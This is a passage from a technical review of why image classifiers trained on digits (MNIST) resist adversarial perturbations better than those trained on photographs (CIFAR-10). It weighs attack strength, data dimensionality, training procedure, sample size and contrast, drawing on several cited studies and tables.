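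The 20 runs differ in their starting weights and in the random order and pairing of their training images, so the significance tests can rule out luck in training as the cause of a difference. They can't show that other collections of digits and objects would behave the same way, because the study has only one of each. Welch's test also treats the runs as unrelated, even though matched runs share starting weights. A paired test would have used this matching, but the choice of test hardly matters for the gap between digits and objects on blended images, because that gap is so large compared with the spread.

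### Pretraining on the other dataset

If images and task shape what a network learns, some of their influence might persist after the network is retrained on another dataset. Kunhardt and colleagues retrained their fully trained CIFAR-10 networks on MNIST and their MNIST networks on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each network on the second dataset.

| Last dataset | Earlier dataset | LeNet | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
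|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0.521 | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.321 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.032 |

Only LeNet showed the pattern expected if robustness carried over. Learning digits first made it slightly more robust on photographs, and learning photographs first made it slightly less robust on digits. Kunhardt and colleagues call this asymmetry visual hysteresis, after physical systems whose state depends on their history. In the fully connected network, both effects were the opposite by the end of training, although learning digits first had helped on photographs in the early epochs. In ResNet50, learning photographs first made no difference to robustness on digits after the first epoch, and learning digits first ended up reducing robustness on photographs.

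They were surprised that learning objects first didn't generally help with digits, because people are thought to build their recognition of written symbols on their experience of objects. They left explaining this result to future work.

These differences are much smaller than the gap between the datasets. The largest is 0.024, for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, while the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 for the same design is 0.433. The 0.024 difference barely passes the significance test, with a t value of about 2.1 against a threshold of about 2.0. The study makes seven kinds of comparison for three designs at six stages, or 126 in all, so about six would pass by chance even if there were no real effects.

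Pretraining also doubles the total amount of training, and there was no control network trained for the extra epochs on its own dataset. The extra training could explain the fully connected network's results. During ordinary training, its score rose steadily on MNIST, from 0.272 to 0.313, and fell steadily on CIFAR-10, from 0.087 to 0.034. The pretrained networks ended slightly higher on MNIST, at 0.321, and slightly lower on CIFAR-10, at 0.032. Longer training doesn't explain the LeNet and ResNet50 results as well.

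### What one attack step can measure

Kunhardt and colleagues chose FGSM because it fooled their networks in preliminary tests and needs little computation, which let them train and attack many more networks. They also argued that a first study that proposed no defence didn't need stronger attacks. They acknowledged that this went against the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini and several other specialists in attacks and defences. Mądry and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2017, citing an earlier paper whose FGSM tests showed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a limit at which an attacker can turn every picture grey.

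The argument about defences is partly convincing, because many of the worst failures of weak attacks involve defences that hide the gradient, and these networks had no defences. But the study ranks networks by how much accuracy they keep under attack. An attack that misses more perturbations on digits than on objects could distort that ranking, even if it fools every network to some extent.

Guessing raises R, because with ten classes it still gives 10% accuracy. A ResNet50 with 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 that fell to guessing at the weakest attack, ε = 0.0125, and stayed there would score about 0.14. The measured average was 0.139, which is therefore no evidence of any robustness. A network that is wrong on every image from ε = 0.0125 onwards still scores 0.021, because R includes the area under the straight line from its clean accuracy down to zero. The fully connected network scored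 0.023 on blended objects, almost the lowest score possible with these nine attack strengths.

Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R would be misleading if the datasets had different numbers of classes. For such cases they suggest d′, a measure from signal detection theory that corrects for guessing. R can still be misleading when the numbers of classes are equal. A network that always gives the same answer has an R of 1, because an attack can't lower its accuracy.

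This may have affected some of the early scores. After one epoch, the LeNet networks that name blended objects had an average R of 0.181 with a standard deviation of 0.195, whereas the deviation was below 0.008 at every later stage. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute such variation to never showing the same blend twice. A single run that was still guessing could account for this one. If 19 runs scored 0.138 and one scored 1, the average would be 0.181 and the standard deviation 0.193.

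At large ε, some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies rise again. FGSM's single step can overshoot the region where the network is reliably wrong, leaving its accuracy near chance. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, since an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can still use a change of 0.05. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats a falling success rate at larger budgets as a sign of a flawed attack.

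A simple fix would be to use, at each ε, the lowest accuracy measured at any strength up to that ε. This would lower the scores of networks whose accuracy rebounds and leave the others unchanged. It would somewhat widen the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It might also change the order of CIFAR-10 and blended objects, since rebounding and guessing make up much of the score in the range where both lie. The comparison between those two is the weaker half of the evidence that the images affect robustness.

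Kunhardt and colleagues asked whether a stronger attack would make the differences larger. It could well make them smaller, because the object networks' scores can't fall much further. With the same nine attack strengths, ResNet50's score could fall by at most 0.12 on CIFAR-10, from 0.139 to 0.021, but by as much as 0.55 on MNIST. On blended images, it could fall by at most 0.06 for objects and by up to 0.28 for digits.

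FGSM may overstate the robustness of the digit networks in particular, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, and this assumption is least reliable at the large perturbation budgets that the digit scores depend on. The object networks mostly fail at small budgets, where a single step works well. Second, when a network is overconfident, its gradient can round to zero, and FGSM then returns the original image unchanged. Networks tend to be most confident on the images they classify most easily, which here are the digits.

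Late in training, between epochs 100 and 125, ResNet50's average R rose from 0.076 to 0.139 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.487 to 0.572 on MNIST. The spread between the CIFAR-10 runs grew from 0.004 to 0.038. Vanishing gradients are at least as plausible an explanation as a real, sudden improvement in robustness in only some of the runs. Running PGD on the same networks with a rescaled output would help to distinguish the two. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks with standard training withstand single-step attacks better, which may partly explain why ResNet50 has the highest MNIST score.

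No later study appears to have repeated the blended-image experiment with PGD, AutoAttack or any other stronger attack, so it remains open whether digit recognition would still be more robust than object recognition. Xiong and colleagues' survey of 77 papers doesn't cite the experiment.

*Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* uses a similar measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. It reports that networks are more robust on images that people recognise at a glance than on images that take people several seconds. Defences also helped more on these easy images. People recognise digits at a glance, so part of the gap between the datasets might come from a different mix of easy and difficult images. But how easy an image is depends partly on what people are asked to recognise in it, and in a blend the digit may be easier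 to make out than the object.

### Are digits robust because they are simple?

Kunhardt and colleagues suggest that MNIST networks are more robust partly because digit images occupy a lower-dimensional subspace, which means that a small set of basic patterns can be combined to approximate any of them, while photographs need a larger set.

Digit images seem to have fewer dimensions than object images by most measures. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and CIFAR-10, meaning the number of independent directions in which images vary around a typical image. Two methods based on distances between neighbouring images gave about 13 and 15 for MNIST, and about 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10. But a third method, which fits flat patches to small groups of images, gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

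For standard training, theory mostly suggests that low-dimensional data make a network less robust. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer and training data that lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. Standard training leaves such networks with large gradients at right angles to the subspace. The data never vary in those directions, so training does not remove the network's initial sensitivity to them, and an attacker can exploit it. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces this sensitivity.

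Haldar and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't depend on the starting weights. Their pictures have D values and fall into clusters, and within each cluster they vary in only d directions, apart from a little noise. Each cluster has its own random offset, with components in all D dimensions, which the network can use to help tell the clusters apart. The offset adds nearly the same amount to a neuron's input for every ordinary picture in a cluster, so relying on it does no harm on those pictures. But an attacker can change that amount by moving a picture in directions where ordinary pictures barely vary.

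With g = D − d, the smallest successful ℓ∞ change in those directions is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\sqrt{2\ln(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}$$

where τ is the typical size of the offset in each pixel value and c is the share of clusters in the smaller of the two classes. If τ² is proportional to d/D, the largest scale the theorem allows, this shrinks roughly as √(d ln g / g). The pictures in the blended-image study all have 3,072 values, so g is almost the same for digits and photographs. With d at about 14 for digits and 30 for photographs, the bound for digits is about two-thirds of the bound for photographs. On this account alone, digits should be slightly easier to attack. The result is only an upper bound for an idealised two-class problem, so the exact ratio means little, but its direction is against the conjecture.

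In simulations with D fixed at 2,000, Haldar and colleagues found that networks became more robust as d increased. They also added a grey border to MNIST digits, which increases only D and leaves the distances between images unchanged, and this made networks easier to attack. Raising the resolution of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels had the same effect, although clean accuracy stayed at 99% and the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed. In preliminary tests by Kunhardt and colleagues, networks were also less robust on enlarged, three-channel digits than on the originals, but those tests used different architectures for the two versions.

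The conjecture also has some support. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the literature that high dimensionality reduces robustness, but they mean the number of values per picture, which the blended-image study kept equal. Their survey also cites theoretical evidence from Amsaleg and colleagues (2021) that a high intrinsic dimension makes attacks easier, which is more relevant to the conjecture.

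The two sides may partly be describing different kinds of training. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists when classes are tightly packed and well separated, but standard training doesn't necessarily find it. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does better because the perturbed images vary in all D directions, so the network is trained in every direction. The low dimension of digits might therefore help adversarially trained networks, but all the networks in the blended-image study had standard training.

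## The view that the training procedure is the main cause

The blended-image study couldn't show how much of its networks' vulnerability came from training. According to the fourth view, most of it comes from training, because trained networks fall far below the highest robust accuracy that the images and the task allow any classifier to reach.

Such a shortfall seems possible. Even the strictest recent estimate of the geometric limit allowed a robust accuracy of about 82% on CIFAR-10, almost twice what the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues achieved. Feature averaging has also been proven, in a simplified model, to make training miss a robust classifier. But the geometric limits are upper bounds, and a classifier that reaches them may not exist. A firmer test needs images whose optimal classifier is known.

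### Datasets with a known optimal classifier

Nobody can compute the optimal classifier for real photographs, because nobody knows the exact probability of each picture. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by drawing new pictures from distributions they had built themselves. They split a real dataset into two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and fitted a separate probability model to each. Each model is a collection of nearly flat Gaussian clusters, and a picture from one cluster has the form

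$$x=\mu+Az+\eta$$

Here μ is the cluster's average picture, A holds a few directions (10 for faces and 6 for digits) in which the cluster's pictures vary a lot, z is a short list of random numbers, and η is slight noise in every pixel. The models give the exact probability density of any picture under each class, and the optimal classifier picks the class with the higher density.

Richardson and Weiss made twelve datasets of faces and three of digit pairs this way. The pictures are slightly blurred but fairly realistic. Networks trained on the artificial faces were only about 5 points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real faces.

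The noise η largely determines whether the optimal classifier is robust. If the noise is very small and equal in all clusters, and the clusters have similar shapes, the optimal classifier in effect assigns each picture to the nearest cluster. Suppose the closest clusters of different classes are a distance D apart. A picture lying almost exactly on its own cluster then has to move at least D/2 before a cluster of another class becomes nearer, however many pixels the picture has.

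Unequal noise can make even the optimal classifier fragile. For example, two classes might both be centred on zero along a single direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Their densities are equal about 0.03 from the centre, so the optimal classifier gives the first label only to images within that distance. It is right almost 99% of the time, but an attacker can push nearly any image of the first class over the boundary with a tiny change.

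Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric version of each dataset, with equal noise, and an asymmetric version, in which each class also had one very noisy cluster. For male and female faces, fooling the optimal classifier took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, the averages were 3.0 and 0.5. On faces, changes below about 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes of around 3 plainly alter the picture. The image distribution can therefore make even the optimal classifier vulnerable to small changes.

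The symmetric datasets are the useful ones for testing the training procedure, because a robust and accurate classifier is known to exist. Richardson and Weiss trained convolutional networks on them, along with two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), an older method that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. A linear SVM can only separate the classes with a flat boundary. A kernel SVM compares the picture x with stored training pictures x_i:

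$$f(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i a_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2}+b\Big)$$

Training sets the weights a_i and the constant b. When γ is small, each comparison varies slowly as the picture changes, so the boundary is smooth.

The table shows the average ℓ2 change that reversed each classifier's decision in the five symmetric datasets for which the paper prints exact values.

| Dataset | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Network's share of optimal | Linear SVM | Kernel SVM |
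|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 27% | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Faces, eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 25% | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Faces, heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 27% | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 62% | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 70% | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The convolutional network had a clean accuracy of at least 98% on all fifteen symmetric datasets, but it was always easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, nor did training it on up to a million images. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network had much lower clean accuracy.

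These results are good evidence that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. Optimizing for clean accuracy does little to favor a robust classifier here, because many boundaries separate the classes perfectly and only some of them stay far from the images. In theory, gradient descent moves towards boundaries with wider margins, but Richardson and Weiss note that this may take exponentially long.

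The kernel SVM's results are harder to interpret because some of its robustness may have come at the expense of accuracy. Trained on the same pictures, it came much closer than the network to the optimal classifier's robustness, but its clean accuracy on the artificial faces ranged from 86% to 100%. On pairs of real CIFAR-10 classes, it was again more robust than the network, but its clean accuracy was 7% lower on average.

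Richardson and Weiss also used a simpler attack on the SVMs and the optimal classifier than on the networks, although a stronger attack gave similar results where they tried it. Theory provides a further check on the result for the optimal classifier, but not for the kernel SVM. Male and female faces were on average 6.2 from the nearest cluster of the other class, and half of that distance, 3.1, is close to the measured 3.3.

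### How many examples robustness requires

Richardson and Weiss could draw as many training images as they wanted, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that this shortage matters for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network was evidently large enough to be robust on the training images, since it classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack. On MNIST, the difference between training and test accuracy under attack was small.

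To find out how many examples robustness requires, they studied a simple model in which each picture has d values and a label y of +1 or −1:

$$x=y\theta+\sigma\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d),\qquad \|\theta\|_2=\sqrt d$$

The list θ is the average image of the positive class, and its values typically have a magnitude of about 1. The noise level σ is of order d^(1/4), so for large d the noise in any one value is much larger than the signal.

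A single training example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. Multiplying the example by its label gives w, a noisy copy of θ. The classifier labels a new picture x by the sign of the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. Each product is weak evidence about the label, but over d values the evidence adds up to about d and the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker can make the noise in w add up instead. Changing each value by ε in the direction that hurts most lowers the score by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. If w is an average over n examples, the noise in each wᵢ is about σ/√n, so the attack can lower the score by roughly εdσ/√n. This stays below the signal d only if

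$$n\gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples of this order is enough for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half. The attacker in this proof estimates θ from the training examples, then subtracts the estimate from positive pictures or adds it to negative ones. The two classes then differ only in ways that the examples didn't reveal, so a classifier built from those examples can do no better than guess.

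In this model, a classifier that used the true θ would withstand an ℓ∞ change of almost 1 in every value. Vulnerability comes entirely from having too few examples, and a better algorithm can't make up for that.

Their second model resembles black-and-white digits. Each pixel value is +1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern at that pixel with a probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so that example is also enough for 99% robust accuracy. A linear classifier can't round, and in this model it again needs many more examples to be robust.

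Two image distributions can therefore require the same number of training examples for clean accuracy but differ by a factor of order √d in the number required for robustness. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, although the real factor could be quite different because the theorem's constants are unknown. This means that images can affect robustness without changing the highest level achievable, by making that level easier or harder to reach through training.

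Experiments on real images fit this account. When Schmidt and colleagues built fixed rounding-like filters into a network's first layer, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not close to binary. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

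Noise in the training labels can also make a classifier less robust, as Sanyal and colleagues showed for memorised errors. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved a related result for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. A model with many more parameters than training examples can fit noisy training values exactly and still predict new ones almost perfectly. But an adversarial ℓ2 change of size α to the input adds at least α²‖θ̂‖² to the model's expected squared error, where θ̂ is the list of fitted parameters.

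If there is enough noise, fitting it makes ‖θ̂‖ grow without limit as the dataset grows, while the true parameters stay bounded. The learned rule is then vulnerable even though the true rule is robust. Without noise, ‖θ̂‖ never exceeds the norm of the true parameters, and the problem disappears. Hao and Zhang obtained similar results for a simplified model of a two-layer network, but the theory doesn't quantify how much of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10 comes from noisy labels.

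### Which features training selects

Training also affects which of several useful patterns a network relies on. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple classifiers. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

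To test the bias on pictures, they placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every picture in one class had a 0 above an automobile, and every picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. They trained four modern network designs on the joined pictures, then replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. Replacing the photograph did not change the networks' accuracy, but replacing the digit reduced it to chance, which showed that all four had learned to use only the digit.

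Two later papers paired each of the ten digits with its own CIFAR-10 class. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), the network again relied mainly on the digits. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposed an extra training penalty to make networks use the photographs as well.

A network that ignores useful features is easier to attack. Suppose that d features each predict the label and that an attacker can reverse any one of them with a change of about 1. Fooling a classifier that averages all d features means altering a sizeable share of them, which takes an ℓ2 change of order √d, whereas a change of about 1 is enough to fool a classifier that uses only one. Shah and colleagues proved that training can lead a network with one hidden layer to rely on one feature in this way. When a one-piece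 feature and a three-band feature both predicted the label perfectly, training gave the simpler one weights larger by a factor of at least order √d.

In experiments on artificial data, the networks used the simplest feature even when it predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time and the other features always did. Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still ignored the complex ones. On the joined pictures, a single perturbation that worked across many images used 99.3% of its budget on the digit.

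The results on joined pictures can't explain why digit classifiers are more robust than object classifiers. Networks that relied on the digits were vulnerable to changes in those digits, so a simple feature isn't necessarily robust. Kunhardt and colleagues paired digits and objects at random in their blended images, so an object network couldn't use the digit as a shortcut. Simplicity bias could still contribute to the gap if the simplest features that identify an object are more fragile than the simplest ones that identify a digit. That is plausible, but Shah and colleagues did not test it.

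Simplicity bias doesn't always reduce robustness. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and fine-tuned them on several image collections. Models with a weaker bias tended to be more robust to direct attacks such as PGD, but those with a stronger bias did better against perturbations computed on a different network.

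### What better training achieved on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 offers a nearly controlled test of the view that training is the main cause. The test photographs, the ten classes and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 have stayed the same since 2017, while the training has changed. Over that time, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.04% to 75.28%. At least 31 points of the original shortfall therefore came from how researchers built and trained their networks, including the number of training images.

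Comparisons between similar networks help show which changes mattered. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) both give results for PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their training data included 50 million artificial CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used generated images to train convolutional networks of many sizes.

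| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after | Attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training replaced by a refined method, small network | 46.95% | 50.09% | AutoAttack | *Time-Efficient Evaluation* and *Robust Alignment* |
| Generated images raised from none to 90% of the training mix | 56.85% | 73.77% | PGD | Wu and colleagues |
| Larger transformer, same number of epochs | 71.31% | 72.17% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
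| Same transformer, three times as many epochs | 71.31% | 72.52% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
| Larger transformer and five times as many epochs | 71.31% | 74.97% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |
| Smaller network trained on more images, same computing cost | 70.69% | 71.59% | AutoAttack | Bartoldson and colleagues |

The largest improvement, 17 points, came from the generated images, with the same network design, number of epochs and attack. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, from 77.16% to 94.40%, so the extra images helped with ordinary generalisation as well as robustness. Convolutional networks might gain less, because transformers need unusually large amounts of data. Still, the result agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 suffers from too few examples.

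With enough generated images, the real training photographs were almost unnecessary. The transformer trained only on generated images scored 73.56% under PGD, close to the score with the best mixture of real and generated images. A convolutional network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

Their best network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples. Amini and colleagues raised this to the current record of 75.28% without retraining the network. For each internal feature, they computed the average over the training set and replaced any value close to it with that average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit them. Replacing these values also makes their gradient zero, which could hinder gradient attacks. AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack is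 rarely the most damaging on CIFAR-10, so part of the 1.6-point gain may come from perturbations being harder to find.

### How far more training could go

Bartoldson and colleagues used their results to predict what still larger networks and datasets would achieve. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula. For generated images of perfect quality it is

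$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E are larger when the generated images are of lower quality. Converted to accuracy, the fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%.

Getting there by scale alone would be impractical. They estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network needed more than 10²¹ operations. The prediction extends the fitted curve over many orders of magnitude and is based on one family of convolutional networks, so the estimates of both the compute and the plateau are rough. A better design or training method could change them.

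If the plateau is roughly right, the 2017 network was about 46 points below it, and researchers have since closed about two-thirds of that gap. No amount of this kind of training would close the remaining gap of about 10 points between the plateau and perfect accuracy. Three members of the research team tried to classify the perturbed images that had fooled their network, and their results implied an average human accuracy of about 90% on the full set. They made errors partly because some of the images no longer clearly showed their original object. That part of the limit comes from the images, the labels and the attack budget, and would remain under any training procedure.

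### Why the same training works better on digits

The training procedure explains much of the vulnerability on photographs, but not why digit classifiers are more robust. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the same kind of adversarial training on digits and photographs, and the digit network did far better even against much larger perturbations. A weakness shared by both training procedures can't produce that difference on its own. Something about the images or the task must make this kind of training less effective on photographs.

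In Richardson and Weiss's results, the optimal classifier withstood changes of about 3 to 4 on both faces and digits. The convolutional network withstood about a quarter of the optimal change on faces and about two-thirds on digits. Training therefore lost robustness on both datasets, but much more on faces. The datasets differ in both images and task, so the comparison can't show which was responsible for the larger loss on faces.

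The amount of training required also differs. The 2017 digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which was fairly simple and trained on 60,000 images, scored 88.50% when Croce and Hein later tested it with AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 models needed hundreds of millions of training samples to reach about 74%, even with an attack budget roughly a tenth as large. The models of Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the image distribution is the reason, because robustness can be learned from fewer samples when pixels are nearly binary. Ding and colleagues tested the effect of the images more directly by saturating the CIFAR-10 photographs and keeping the training method the same. Robust accuracy under PGD rose by 36 points, slightly more than all the improvements in training have achieved on the original photographs, although rounding may explain much of that rise.

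The projections for CIFAR-10 don't support the argument, which a defender of the fourth view might make, that the difference is temporary and both kinds of classifier would approach similar ceilings with enough data and better methods. The best MNIST network in the 2020 tests has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. That is above the 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to level off, at a budget of 8/255 and with unlimited training.

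## Whether a perturbation of a given size means the same on digits and objects

Comparing robustness across datasets requires a common unit for the attacker's changes, and most studies use ε. Kunhardt and colleagues attacked all their networks at the same values of ε, up to 0.3, so that a stronger attack on one dataset couldn't explain the differences in robustness. But a change of 0.1 is small compared with the contrast between a white stroke and a black background, and it may be large compared with the contrast between a grey cat and a grey wall. If the same ε is a stronger attack on some images than on others, part of the measured gap in robustness comes from the choice of unit.

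### Contrast in the blended images

A blended image is F = 0.5M + 0.5C, where M is the digit and C the photograph. After an attack δ it becomes

$$F+\delta=0.5\,(M+2\delta)+0.5\,C$$

Changing the blend by δ is therefore the same as changing the digit by 2δ before blending. For a network that classifies the digit, a perturbation limit of ε on the blend acts like a limit of 2ε on the original digit.

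The following calculation is this report's own, not one that Kunhardt and colleagues made. It estimates how far halving the contrast would lower the score R if nothing else changed. If f(ε) is a network's accuracy on MNIST, its accuracy on the blend would be f(2ε). Substituting u = 2ε in the definition of R, with ε₁ = 0.3, gives

$$R_{\text{blend}}=\frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1}f(2\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{R}{2}+\frac{1}{2f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_{\varepsilon_1}^{2\varepsilon_1}f(u)\,du$$

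The last term can't be negative, so the new score is at least half the old one. The size of that term depends on the accuracy on MNIST between ε = 0.3 and 0.6, which the study didn't measure. If accuracy were at chance in that range, the term would add about 0.05.

| Network | R on MNIST | Half of it | Half, plus guessing beyond 0.3 | Measured R, blended digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.260 | 0.311 | 0.239 |
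| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.286 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.207 | 0.150 |

All three measured scores are close to half the MNIST score. Even allowing for guessing, lower contrast could account for 65% to 85% of the drop from MNIST to blended digits, which is the study's main evidence that image statistics affect robustness. Halved contrast could also account for all of the smaller drop from CIFAR-10 to blended objects.

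The match may be partly a coincidence. If the networks did better than guessing beyond 0.3, contrast explains less of the fall. The limits on pixel values have the opposite effect, because most pixels in a blend can move both up and down, unlike the black and white pixels of a digit. This gives the attacker more room than the calculation assumes and might explain why two of the scores are slightly below half. Ding and colleagues found that these limits had little effect, but they tested adversarially trained networks.

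Training doesn't scale exactly with contrast either. A network could make up for halved contrast by doubling the weights in its first layer, but Kunhardt and colleagues used the same starting weights, learning rates and penalty on large weights for both kinds of image. The calculation also leaves out that the photograph behind the digit may itself lower robustness.

Blending also lowers the perturbation size needed to erase the information a classifier relies on. The digit adds between 0 and 0.5 to each pixel of the blend, so an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.25 can make that contribution uniform and erase the digit. The same is true of the photograph. At the two highest attack strengths, 0.25 and 0.3, even the best possible classifier could therefore do no better than guess under the worst perturbation, whether it had to identify the digit or the photograph. On MNIST, this happens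 at 0.5, which is outside the range tested.

The comparison between digit and object networks on the blended images holds up better, because both halves lose the same share of their contrast. Digits do start with somewhat more. The standard deviation of pixel values is about 0.31 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a ratio of about 1.2. But multiplying contrast by k replaces f(ε) with f(ε/k), and this can raise R by a factor of at most k:

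$$R_k=\frac{k}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1/k}f(u)\,du\le kR$$

The digit networks scored between 2.7 and 6.5 times as high as the object networks on the blended images, so a factor of 1.2 can't explain the difference. Overall contrast is a crude measure, though, because the details that separate a cat from a dog may have much lower contrast than the whole photograph.

### How far apart the classes are

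In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes by finding the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). The table leaves out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The last column gives accuracy after adversarial training, under a 10-step PGD attack at the budget in the second column.

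| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Budget as a share of that half | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 27% | 97.2% and 98.0% (two networks) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 29% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 66% | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 6% | 82.3% |

Half the distance matters because a theorem in the same paper shows that, for any smaller perturbation budget, giving each picture the label of the nearest class achieves perfect clean and robust accuracy. Pal and colleagues have a similar result for fully separated classes.

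The theorem requires knowing every image that could occur in each class, whereas a real classifier has only a sample. Yang and colleagues argue that very close pairs must be rare, since they found none between the test and training images either. But separated classes can still be hard to tell apart. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other examples of its own class. A classifier that goes by the nearest training example would then misclassify it.

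Relative to the distance between classes, the usual perturbation budget is larger for digits than for photographs. A budget of 0.3 is 81% of half that distance on MNIST, while 8/255 is only 30% of it on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used budgets that happen to be almost equal by this measure, at 27% on MNIST and 29% on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy still differs by more than 50 points between the two datasets.

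The range of ε that Kunhardt and colleagues used has the opposite bias. Its upper end of 0.3 is below the half-distance on MNIST but almost three times the half-distance on CIFAR-10. To cover the same share of the separation as on MNIST, the CIFAR-10 range should end at about 0.086, which would make it 3.5 times shorter. By the inequality above, this could raise R by at most a factor of 3.5, to 0.34 for LeNet, 0.48 for ResNet50 and 0.12 for the fully connected network. The MNIST scores of 0.52, 0.57 and 0.31 would still be higher.

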